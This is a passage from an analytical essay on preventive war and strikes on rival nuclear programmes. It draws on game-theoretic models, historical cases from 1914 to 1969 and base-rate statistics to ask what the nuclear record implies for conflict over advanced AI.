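A state that doesn't attack may still have to pay to deter its rival. Powell describes a separate route to war in which the declining state could deter its rival forever, but deterrence costs so much that fighting looks cheaper. He quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953, when the Soviet Union had the bomb but not yet a large nuclear force. Eisenhower expected deterrence to work, but he worried that paying for it indefinitely would drive the country either to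 war or to "some form of dictatorial government", and that Americans might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment for them. In the rule, L should include the cost of deterrence as well as the harm the rival might do.

A leader may also weigh a war differently than the country would. Powell models a case in which a faction in power is more likely to keep office if it fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may then choose a war that leaves both countries worse off, because it prefers its share of a smaller total to the risk of having almost no share of a larger one. Leaders who think this way put less weight on N than their citizens would, though few leaders would keep office after a nuclear exchange.

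### Small gains could also explain restraint

The table gives both targets the same L. *Known Unknowns*, by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), gives a reason to doubt that. In their account, a new weapon shifts power most when its owner starts out weak. A weak state that gets the bomb goes from being easy to coerce or invade to being very dangerous to attack. A state that could already fight a long war against any opponent gains less, because its rivals were already cautious. A strike on a weak state therefore has both a larger benefit and a lower cost.

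Powell's condition gives the same result in numbers, because a state's chance of winning can't rise above 100 percent. A state that would win 5 percent of the time can gain up to 95 percentage points, while one that would win half the time can gain at most 50. If a weapon guaranteed victory, the declining state would therefore accept a war that destroyed nearly half of the prize to stop a weak state from getting the weapon, but no more than a third to stop an equal.

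Suppose the great power's new weapon would inflict a loss of 30 on its rival instead of 100. The expected gain from striking then falls from 9 to 2.7, which is less than the cost of 3 for striking the weak target. On these numbers, a government would not bomb the great power even if the cost were as low as that of bombing Syria.

As the opening section showed, small gains and high costs would produce the same record but lead to different forecasts for AI. To the extent that small gains have protected great powers, a technology that can shift power between them removes that protection. The nuclear cases contain few such technologies, perhaps none after the 1950s, because adding warheads to a large arsenal barely changes what either side can demand. Whether AGI would be such a technology is disputed. Fearon doubts it in Kreps and colleagues, while the essay *Will competition over advanced AI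 lead to war* argues that commitment problems in the approach to superintelligence pose a significant risk of war.

Eisenhower's letter is some evidence against the idea that small gains explain everything. The Soviet Union was already a great power in 1953, and he thought its growing arsenal was serious enough to raise the question of war. At least one president therefore saw a large L and did not strike, which fits the cost argument better, though a single letter shows only what one leader was prepared to consider.

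Debs and Monteiro's main result concerns the fact that arming is a choice, whereas Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, much as one might treat a country's economic growth. In the oil example, A gets 70 over the two years if it never builds the weapon, since it has to leave B the 130 that B could win by fighting. If A builds it openly, B attacks and A expects 50, so A does better not to build. When everyone can see the investment, the threat of a strike is enough to deter it, and no strike takes place.

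Secrecy changes this, because if A can build the weapon without B noticing, A collects 30 this year and 90 next year, or 120 in all. B knows A has this incentive and may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the weapons programme that Washington feared did not exist. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it will be used against states that are not arming.

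In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect understanding between A and B brings peace because A can stop the shift, but in Fearon's they can still fight because neither can stop it. A nuclear programme is closer to Debs and Monteiro's case, since a government can halt it. AI development is harder to place. Private companies competing for customers do much of it, and a government might be unable to stop the shift, or might refuse to because the same systems drive its economy.

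### What could be stable

Calling the pattern stable can mean that leaders will keep weighing gains against costs, or that great powers will keep leaving each other's programmes alone. The rule in the table could hold for another century while the outcome changes, because the outcome depends on the size of the gains and costs.

In the great-power column, only L can reverse the answer by itself. If q rises to 1, the gain is 30 against a cost of 110, and if retaliation becomes impossible, the gain is 9 against 10. Several moderate changes together can also reverse it. If L doubles to 200, q doubles to 0.6 and the chance of large retaliation falls from 10 percent to 2, the gain is 36 against a cost of 30. A new technology could raise L and q, and a less provocative kind of attack could lower r. The same reasoning would then favor a strike, and no one could have predicted the change from the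 earlier record.

Nobody can observe the rule's inputs directly, so anyone can choose numbers afterwards that fit what happened. For example, a strike can be explained by a high L, and restraint by a high N. The explanation can be tested only with evidence of what leaders believed at the time.

The United States and Israel both considered striking the Syrian reactor in 2007. President Bush feared a political backlash, which made K high for him, and he decided against a strike. Israel borders Syria and had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, so its L was higher, and Prime Minister Olmert went ahead. Both decisions fit the rule, but a forecaster in early 2007 who knew the rule perfectly and had to guess how each man saw the risks could easily have got either decision wrong.

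## When the target was an equal or stronger rival

Historians have good records of what leaders believed when they considered war against rivals far more dangerous than Iraq or Syria. In 1914 and 1941, a government that feared decline chose war. In three later cases, between 1945 and 1969, governments considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme but held back.

The cases differ in motive and in the rival's strength. Germany and Japan fought because they expected to be weaker later, not to stop a rival from building a particular weapon. China was not the equal of either superpower in the 1960s, but it had fought American-led forces to a stalemate in Korea, and nobody expected it to accept a raid quietly, as Syria did in 2007.

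### Germany in 1914

German generals feared how strong the Russian army would soon become. Russia had rebuilt quickly after losing a war to Japan in 1905, and in 1914 it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by almost 40 percent by 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, because most of the German army was supposed to defeat France before turning east. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it, and that he refused.

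At the end of July, Moltke warned the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the war would wreck the civilization of most of Europe for decades. A day or so later he was pressing for mobilization.

The murder of the Austrian archduke at Sarajevo gave Germany an occasion for war, and Berlin promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Levy, drawing on the German historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that it would look like the aggressor. This would help win over the Social Democrats at home and might keep Britain out.

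Historians disagree about how far fear of Russia explains all this. Fischer stressed Germany's ambition to dominate Europe, which did not depend on Russia's railway building. Others think Bethmann Hollweg hoped for a local war or a diplomatic victory and accepted the risk of a larger war, which is close to Fearon's reading. The best-known evidence of the chancellor's fear is a remark that the future belonged to Russia, which appears in the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler. Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the entries for July 1914.

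The fear may also have been exaggerated. German industry was growing faster than Britain's or France's, and another twenty years of peace might have left Germany the strongest power in Europe. But Moltke acted on the forecast he believed. Most of the critics could accept a modest version of the preventive reading, in which German leaders would have taken fewer risks in 1914 if they had thought time was on their side.

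### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked the United States, which had roughly ten times its industrial capacity. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it sent troops into southern Indochina. The United States, Britain and the Dutch responded by cutting off its oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for less than two years of war. The United States would resume trade only on terms that Japanese leaders took to mean withdrawing from China.

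Japan's naval position was also about to worsen. Its navy was about 70 percent as strong as the American navy at the end of 1941. The Japanese naval staff expected the figure to fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, as the ships that Congress had ordered in 1940 entered service. The chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without surgery but might survive a dangerous operation.

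Japan's leaders planned to cripple the US Pacific fleet, seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and defend a ring of islands until the Americans, who were also worried about Germany, agreed to a settlement. They did not plan to conquer the United States. Japan had ended its war with Russia in 1905 through a negotiated peace, which made the plan seem less far-fetched. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, promised success for six months or a year and had no confidence about what would follow.

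The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 1988 study of the war's origins that Japan's leaders were not irrational or suicidal. They had debated for months between two courses they found terrible. American officials had meant economic pressure to discourage further expansion, but it threatened to bring Japan's navy to a halt and so made waiting look worse than fighting.

Japan could be certain of retaliation, so r was 1 in the previous section's rule, s × q × L > K + r × N. Suppose its leaders valued the loss from giving way at 1,000, were sure of suffering it, and thought war had a 30 percent chance of averting it. The expected gain from attacking was 300. If the direct cost K was 10, the attack made sense only if they expected the harm from American retaliation to be less than 290. A war that ended in a compromise might have done that little harm. The actual war left most of Japan's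 large cities in ruins and the country under occupation.

### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–54

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation, and American planners considered it. Gentile, a historian of American air power, writes that the idea of striking first at an enemy who seemed to be preparing an atomic attack became widespread after the war. Officers and officials were often cryptic in recommending it, because Americans liked to think their country never struck first.

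An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably not have worked. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948, and it did not know where all the important Soviet nuclear sites were. That year the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a committee to study what an atomic air offensive could achieve. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the committee concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to win the war, and planners built this conclusion into their next emergency war plan. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than 2 million, so a preventive war would have meant raising a mass army again.

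American leaders also thought they had time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that August. The years of monopoly are weaker evidence of Truman's tolerance for a dangerous rival than they seem, because for most of that time he did not think the danger was close.

The Soviet test and the Communist victory in China made officials more fearful. Paul Nitze, a State Department planner, thought in early 1950 that the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. He was then drafting NSC-68, a secret paper on American strategy. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, points out that NSC-68 went well beyond containing the Soviet Union. The aim was to build up so much military power that Moscow would have to retreat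 without a shot being fired. But NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it repugnant and partly because an atomic attack seemed unlikely to make the Kremlin surrender.

Some officials disagreed in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned his remarks. A week later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week.

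Chance also played a part in the restraint of the early 1950s. Trachtenberg argues that Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, might have taken a very tough line with Moscow as soon as he had the means. In late 1950 Congress and the president agreed to rearm, but the military balance took two years to shift, and by then the administration was about to leave office. Nitze complained in January 1953 that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone else.

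Eisenhower inherited the stronger position, and he raised the possibility of war himself in the letter to his secretary of state quoted earlier. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that he consider bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. That June Eisenhower told senior officers that even victory would leave them with a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what they would do with it. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone proposing a preventive war. Trachtenberg finds that the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of the year.

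The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) generalizes from such episodes, arguing that no American president who faced nuclear war thought dominating the enemy at every level was achievable or safe. Eisenhower fits this claim well. Truman is a weaker example in the years when only the United States had the bomb, because his planners doubted that it could win a war even then.

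### The United States and China, 1963–64

Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct what his administration considered doing about it. They found contingency plans for air attacks and presidential interest in covert action, even though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later described the discussions as just talk.

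Officials worried less about a Chinese attack on the United States than about the political effects in Asia. They expected China's neighbours to move closer to Beijing, American influence to shrink, and India and perhaps Japan to build bombs. They did not assume that China wanted the bomb for conquest. A State Department study of October 1963, cited by the National Security Archive, described the bomb's value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory.

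In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. They included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids on nuclear sites and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, the air force general who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic because China might sign under pressure and cheat later, and an American attack carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. He wrote that Soviet help could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

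In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was publicly feuding with Mao, but he was not interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, since those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suspect that he could not risk being caught plotting with Washington against another communist state.

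Taiwan was much keener. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, offered commandos for a raid if the Americans would provide aircraft and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation based more on hope than on realistic appraisal, like the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

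Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful analysis, which began with how dangerous a nuclear China would be. He concluded in 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reply in kind. He also judged that Chinese leaders had been cautious with their forces and would probably stay cautious.

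In April 1964 he assessed the strike itself. Destroying the programme would remove India's most immediate reason for building a bomb. But American intelligence might have missed some sites, and China would probably rebuild underground within four or five years. China might also hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in East Asia, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. He judged that the threat did not justify these risks.

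President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test seemed close. They preferred to let the test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, but agreed to reconsider bombing the sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to approach Moscow once more. Johnson approved all of this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Burr and Richelson think this reply effectively settled the matter. Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate, though Burr and Richelson cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

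China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The Americans had assumed that it would use plutonium and had mistaken part of the Baotou complex for a reactor that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. That plant had produced its first satisfactory material in January, but American analysts still described it as behind schedule in August. A raid on Baotou that year would therefore have missed the plant that was already supplying the bomb's uranium.

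The argument in Washington continued after the test, with some officials advocating preventive attacks and others wanting to negotiate with China (Gavin 2020, *How Dangerous?*). Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, which recommended using every policy short of preventive action to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. In November the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, still thought China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. Johnson kept the bombing of North Vietnam separate from any attack on China's nuclear sites.

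### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later it was Moscow that sounded out Washington. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again in Central Asia in August. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of nuclear weapons, few of which could have reached important Soviet cities. Soviet leaders feared what China might do with a larger arsenal, particularly because Mao had thrown his own government into chaos during the Cultural Revolution.

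On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. American officials replied that they would be deeply concerned. Nixon had already told his advisers that seeing China smashed would not be in American interests. But according to one history that Burr and Richelson cite, he seriously considered giving the Soviet Union tacit support.

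It is unclear whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat. Fuhrmann counts this as a strike that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated, but Burr and Richelson leave the question open. If the aim was to frighten China into negotiating, it succeeded. The Soviet premier met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. Many Chinese leaders left the capital that month in case the talks were cover for an attack.

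The fullest account of the Soviet argument comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who defected in 1978. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good with very large nuclear weapons. Other officers doubted that a limited strike would work and feared an endless war with a country of 800 million people. He wrote that the expected American reaction also weighed heavily. Shevchenko was not present at the discussions, so his account is mainly useful as evidence of the kinds of argument Soviet officials made. China's few bombs do not seem to have been the main obstacle, though they must have made a limited strike look riskier.

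### Why governments held back

Fear of retaliation appears in all three cases of restraint, but before 1969 it was almost entirely fear of conventional retaliation. Washington worried about the Soviet army in Europe, and later about attacks on Taiwan and American bases in Asia. The damage from such retaliation doesn't depend on how frightening the rival's programme is, so a government that feared a large enough loss from holding back could decide to accept it, as Moltke was willing to. The retaliation that a nuclear-armed great power could inflict today is far worse than anything Truman or Johnson had to consider, so only a correspondingly greater fear would outweigh it.

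Doubt about success holds up better as the feared loss grows, because s multiplies L in the rule. If a strike removes only a tenth of the risk, doubling the feared loss from 100 to 200 adds at most 10 to the expected gain. Robert Johnson's estimate that a raid would gain four or five years is a reason for this kind of doubt. However, a badly frightened government might respond to a low s by planning a bigger attack. The Joint Chiefs did so in December 1963 when they proposed studying nuclear strikes, and Grechko reportedly wanted the same thing in 1969. Japan went to war despite a low chance of success because its leaders thought the alternative was certain ruin.

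The argument that the danger was tolerable would be the first to fail, because leaders who feared a greater loss would not believe it. That argument seems to have mattered a great deal in 1964. Kennedy had called a nuclear China intolerable before anyone in his government had studied the question in detail, and he probably never saw Robert Johnson's study, which reached the opposite conclusion. Lyndon Johnson received short summaries of it. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, argued that the studies had underestimated the threat, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. But China did not become more aggressive, and Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking it would have done far more harm than good. Robert Johnson could support his forecast with years of cautious Chinese behaviour, but nobody will have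 a comparable record for a technology that does not yet exist.

The other superpower's refusal twice helped to stop an attack on China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev would not join Kennedy in 1963, and Nixon's officials would not endorse a Soviet strike in 1969. Each time, the country that refused was a rival of the one asking and had something to lose from the attack. In a future case, a third power that feared the target's programme as much as the attacker did might help, and an attacker that was afraid enough might not ask.

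Moral and legal objections are the hardest to weigh. Ridgway and NSC-68 stated them plainly, and Robert Johnson expected critics to see an attack on China as a refusal to accept the country's place in the world. Someone who thinks preventive war is wrong in itself will not change their mind because the danger has grown. But in all three cases there were also practical arguments against attacking, so none shows whether the moral and legal objections would have been enough on their own. In 2025 and 2026 similar objections did not stop the United States from attacking Iran, a much weaker opponent. Practical and moral doubts were also mixed in smaller cases that did not lead to a strike, such as Egypt's plans against Israel's reactor at Dimona, India's against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and the United States' against North Korea's site at Yongbyon.

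### Preventive wars between great powers

The American decisions give the cost argument some support that does not depend on nuclear retaliation. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, its main rival, even though the Soviets were working to build their own. Levy thinks a shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive response when it crosses an important military threshold, and he gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example. The United States let the Soviet Union cross it in 1949 and China in 1964. The prospect of a long war against a very large country was apparently enough to deter an attack, at least when leaders doubted that a strike would work.

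In the older wars, unlike the strikes on weak states, attackers who thought they would soon be in a much worse position were willing to fight powers at least as large as themselves. This was true not only in 1914 and 1941 but also in 1904, when Japan attacked Russia before Russia had finished the railway that would carry its army to the Pacific, and in 1756, when Prussia invaded Saxony because Frederick the Great believed that Austria and Russia were preparing to attack him the following year. Preventive fear was not the only cause of any of these wars. Japan also wanted Korea in 1904 and an empire in 1941, and Germany's ambitions in 1914 are still disputed.

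Much of the difference seems to come from what the leaders expected to happen if they waited. A Soviet or Chinese bomb would take away an American advantage, but the United States would still have the world's largest economy, strong allies and its own nuclear weapons. Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson could all plan to deter the new nuclear power and carry on. Nagano saw no way for Japan to carry on without oil, and Moltke saw none for Germany after 1917. The expected harm of war mattered too, but it did not deter Moltke, who expected a catastrophe, or Japan, which expected a long war against a much stronger enemy.

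American leaders were also quite lucky in when and how they faced the choice. Truman's government lacked the strength to coerce Moscow when it feared the Soviets most, and Kennedy, who had pushed hardest for action against China, died eleven months before the Chinese test. Burr and Richelson say nobody can know what he would have done.

No great power has fought a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival. The United States considered it in the early 1950s, when the Soviet arsenal was small and had little ability to reach American cities, and the Soviet Union may have considered it in 1969, when China's arsenal was even smaller. Neither government thought that its survival as a great power depended on acting at once. Every government that did think so faced a rival without nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show what leaders as desperate as Japan's were in 1941 would do against an enemy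 with a secure nuclear arsenal.

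## What a small and selected record can show

Case histories can explain why Truman or Khrushchev held back, but not which conditions generally make an attack likely. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied those conditions statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons, then tested which features of the two states were associated with an attack.

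### Which states get attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps counted a government as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never took place, if the government asked another country to help it attack a third, or if leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for a strike in private. They did not count plans that stayed within the military staff. India's plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta seems to meet the first test, since Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved it and that India dropped it at the last minute. The Soviet Union meets the second because it asked the United States to help attack South Africa's Y Plant in the 1970s, after detecting what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test.

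In later work, the two authors counted only 16 attacks up to 2007, about 15 of them in the years this study covers. Several were repeat raids on the same sites, and nearly all belong to four conflicts: the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War, Israel's conflict with Iraq, and America's conflict with Iraq.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Israel left Algeria's programme alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. No non-nuclear democracy was attacked, although Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building the bomb or built it. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, thought that Saddam Hussein's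 "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reported a coefficient of 2.845 for prior violent conflict, with a robust standard error of 1.006. Fox, Loomas and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction (with author data & code)*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures. This confirms the arithmetic, but they did not check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices of cases and controls.

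The size of the effect depends on whether the model is a logit or a probit, the usual choices for a yes-or-no outcome. In a logit, a coefficient of 2.845 means that past fighting multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.4 to 124. In a probit, the same coefficient would mean an even larger effect. Past fighting evidently raises the risk, but there are too few cases to tell whether the increase is modest or enormous.

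Part of the effect may have little to do with nuclear weapons. States that have fought each other are more likely to fight again, and a state at war bombs many kinds of targets, which can include nuclear sites, as when Iraq hit Bushehr.

### Retaliation that did not deter

The study's most surprising result is that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation didn't seem to either. In the 2009 draft, Fuhrmann and Kreps presented this as a challenge to existing arguments and concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the 1994 crisis over North Korea, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

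In his later chapter, however, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. He adds that India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared that "the international community would condemn us". He concedes in a note that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

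Both accounts could be right. The 2010 study examines when states attack or consider attacking. To the extent that it counts the two as one outcome, it cannot detect whether fear of retaliation leads states to reject plans they have considered. Retaliation probably matters most when a plan reaches a leader who has to answer for the consequences. A test of attacks alone would address the question more directly, but it would have even fewer cases.

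A small study can also miss real effects. If the model is a logit and the standard error for retaliation was about as large as the one for violent conflict, the threat of retaliation would have to cut the odds of an attack by about 86 percent for the estimate to reach the usual threshold of significance. The study would probably miss an effect that halved the odds.

Signorino and Tarar (2006) report a deeper objection to this kind of test. Researchers usually study deterrence with logits and similar models, which leave out how each side anticipates the other. Here the target moves first, and a government that expects to be bombed may never start a nuclear programme, or may hide it, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. The vulnerable states that go ahead anyway are then unusually determined or secretive, so comparing them with better defended states reveals little about how the risk of retaliation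 affects an attacker's thinking.

### Where the result stops

None of the targets in the main sample had nuclear weapons. "Retaliation" therefore means missiles, commando raids or, at worst, another Korean war, so the study can't show how a government would respond if it risked losing its cities.

The study did not find that non-nuclear states were attacked less often when they could hit back harder. This suggests that the cost argument, which explains the bombing of weak states by their inability to hit back, is not the whole explanation. The argument then has to rest on the restraint shown towards nuclear-armed states, and the study has no data on those.

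This is just as much a problem for the stakes argument. Its second step is that attackers chose targets that could do them little harm. If retaliation made no difference, they were not choosing on that basis, at least among states without nuclear weapons. The claim that frightened governments accept substantial harm also rests on cases where the possible harm was fairly limited. Perry was ready to risk a terrible war in Korea, but not the destruction of the United States.

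The three predictors suggest that the United States would have a strong motive to attack China. The two countries fought in Korea (if a war that ended in 1953 still counts), China is autocratic, and their interests diverge. The second predictor suggests a weaker motive for a Chinese attack on the United States, because the United States is not autocratic.

A cross-national study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative does include nuclear-armed targets. It finds that a state's risk of being attacked, especially over territory, grows as it gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. Fear of nuclear retaliation could explain the drop, but so could the fact that an attack can no longer prevent the state from getting the bomb. The study also finds that the risk does not fall below that of states that never sought the bomb. If fear of retaliation were the main cause, one would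 expect nuclear-armed states to be safer than everyone else, though states that build bombs tend to have worse enemies, which may explain why they are not.

### No attacks in three episodes

In the episodes of 1945–54, 1963–64 and 1969, governments considered attacking the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programme and did not do it. Suppose that every such episode has the same chance x of ending in an attack, and that the episodes are independent. The chance that n of them all pass without an attack is (1 − x)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of x at which this would happen only one time in twenty:

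x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For three episodes the bound is about 63 percent, for ten 26 percent, and for fifty 6 percent. The bound is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out by this standard, not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero. But three episodes without an attack are compatible with quite a strong tendency to attack. If leaders who considered an attack went ahead half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that they held back three times in a row.

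A tighter bound requires more trials, and the easiest way to get them is to count each year as one. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years, and each has faced a nuclear-armed China for 62. That makes 201 years without an attack on a nuclear programme, which lowers the upper bound to 1.5 percent a year. Counting each pair's years twice, because either side could attack, gives 402 trials and halves the bound to 0.7 percent without any new evidence.

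Years are poor trials because in most of them nobody had a pressing reason to attack. Suppose leaders seriously considered attacking in only three of the 201 years, and each time had an even chance of doing so. There would still be a 12.5 percent chance of no attacks at all. A forecaster using the yearly figure would think an attack extremely unlikely, although the chance was 50 percent whenever leaders seriously considered one. Neighbouring years also share leaders, arsenals and alliances. Eisenhower ruled out preventive war in 1954, so his not starting one in 1955 was hardly a new decision.

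The quiet years still show that governments rarely got as far as seriously considering an attack. No proposal to bomb a great power's nuclear programme is known to have reached that stage since 1969. This is reassuring about AI only if governments would also rarely be frightened enough of a rival's AI project to consider attacking it. The yearly bound is also less reassuring over longer periods, since a 1.5 percent chance each year adds up to about 14 percent over a decade.

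All these figures also assume that no sabotage has gone undiscovered.

### Cheap cases and rejected plans

Suppose a government would accept a loss of up to 40 to stop a rival from building a bomb. Over the decades it faces five rivals, whose retaliation would cause losses of 2, 3, 8, 200 and 500, and it attacks only the first three. Because the record of attacks leaves out the rivals that could do more damage, someone who sees only that record learns that the government will accept a loss of 8, but may wrongly conclude that 8 is close to its limit.

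The attacks give a lower bound on what a government will accept, and the rejected plans show that the limit is below 200. The record has no evidence about where the limit falls between the two, because there was no rival for which the figure was 30 or 100.

The real record looks much like this. The 2026 war with Iran gives a lower bound on the losses a government will accept to carry out a preventive strike, if Washington foresaw the losses that war would bring. The rejected plans against the Soviet Union and China give an upper bound. No government is known to have faced a choice clearly between the two, except perhaps the United States in Korea in 1994, and that crisis ended in a deal.

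Bennett argues in *Historical Case Study* that researchers studying rare events can learn from close calls, including plans that were never carried out, as well as from the events themselves. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war only twice, but he identifies twelve cases in which leaders used them, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it.

Examining rejected plans for strikes addresses the selection problem much better than adding more strikes to the record. One weakness of this evidence is that the risk leaders will accept depends on how much they fear the threat. Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought a nuclear China was tolerable, so their refusal to strike is weak evidence about what they would have risked over a threat to the country's survival.

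The second weakness is that the recorded plans are a selected sample. Fuhrmann and Kreps count a plan only if a leader or cabinet member took part. If an attack was so clearly suicidal that no adviser proposed it, there is no memo, so the surviving plans are probably the ones that looked least bad. American archives are also far more open than Soviet or Chinese ones. The lack of serious proposals since 1969 may mean that the consequences were too obvious to discuss, or that nobody was frightened enough to propose an attack, and the archives would look the same in either case.

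### Choosing the comparison class

The table shows how much a forecast depends on which past cases go into it. The simple estimate comes from Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary non-attack to the record so that a short record with no attacks does not produce a forecast of exactly zero.

| Comparison class | Attacks | Simple estimate | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
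| Great powers' nuclear programmes that a rival considered attacking | 0 of 3 | 20% | 63% |
| The same, where the target already had nuclear weapons | 0 of 2 | 25% | 78% |
| Nuclear programmes of other non-nuclear states, outside wars | 4 of 11 | 38% | 65% |
| Years in which two nuclear-armed great powers faced each other | 0 of 201 | 0.5% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Great powers that feared decline, before 1945 | At least 4 of an unknown number | None | None |

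The third row counts each pair of attacker and target once. The attacks are Israel's on Iraq, Syria and Iran and America's on Iran. The cases without an attack are Egypt's plans against Israel, India's against Pakistan and Pakistan's against India, the Soviet approach over South Africa, South Korea's and America's plans against North Korea, and Bush's decision to leave the Syrian reactor to Israel. Other researchers would draw up a slightly different list, and adding or removing one case moves the estimate by several points.

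The second row has a higher estimate than the first only because it has fewer cases. When a forecaster narrows the class to the most relevant cases, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption built into Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome. Adding half a case of each instead would lower the estimate in the first row from 20 percent to 12.5 percent.

Comparing the first and third rows raises a bigger problem for the cost argument. If governments attacked great powers' programmes as readily as weak states', in four cases out of eleven, they would still hold back three times in a row about 26 percent of the time. The counts therefore can't show that great powers' programmes were any safer once a rival had begun to think seriously about attacking them. There are good reasons to believe they were safer, but those reasons come from the minutes and memos, which record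 fears of a long war that nobody had about Syria.

The last row has no estimate because there is no agreed denominator. Prussia in 1756, Japan in 1904 and 1941 and Germany in 1914 come to mind because they fought. Estimating how often fear of decline leads to war also requires counting the powers that declined peacefully, as Britain did when the United States overtook it around 1900. Levy's finding that preventive motives rarely cause wars by themselves suggests that many powers declined peacefully.

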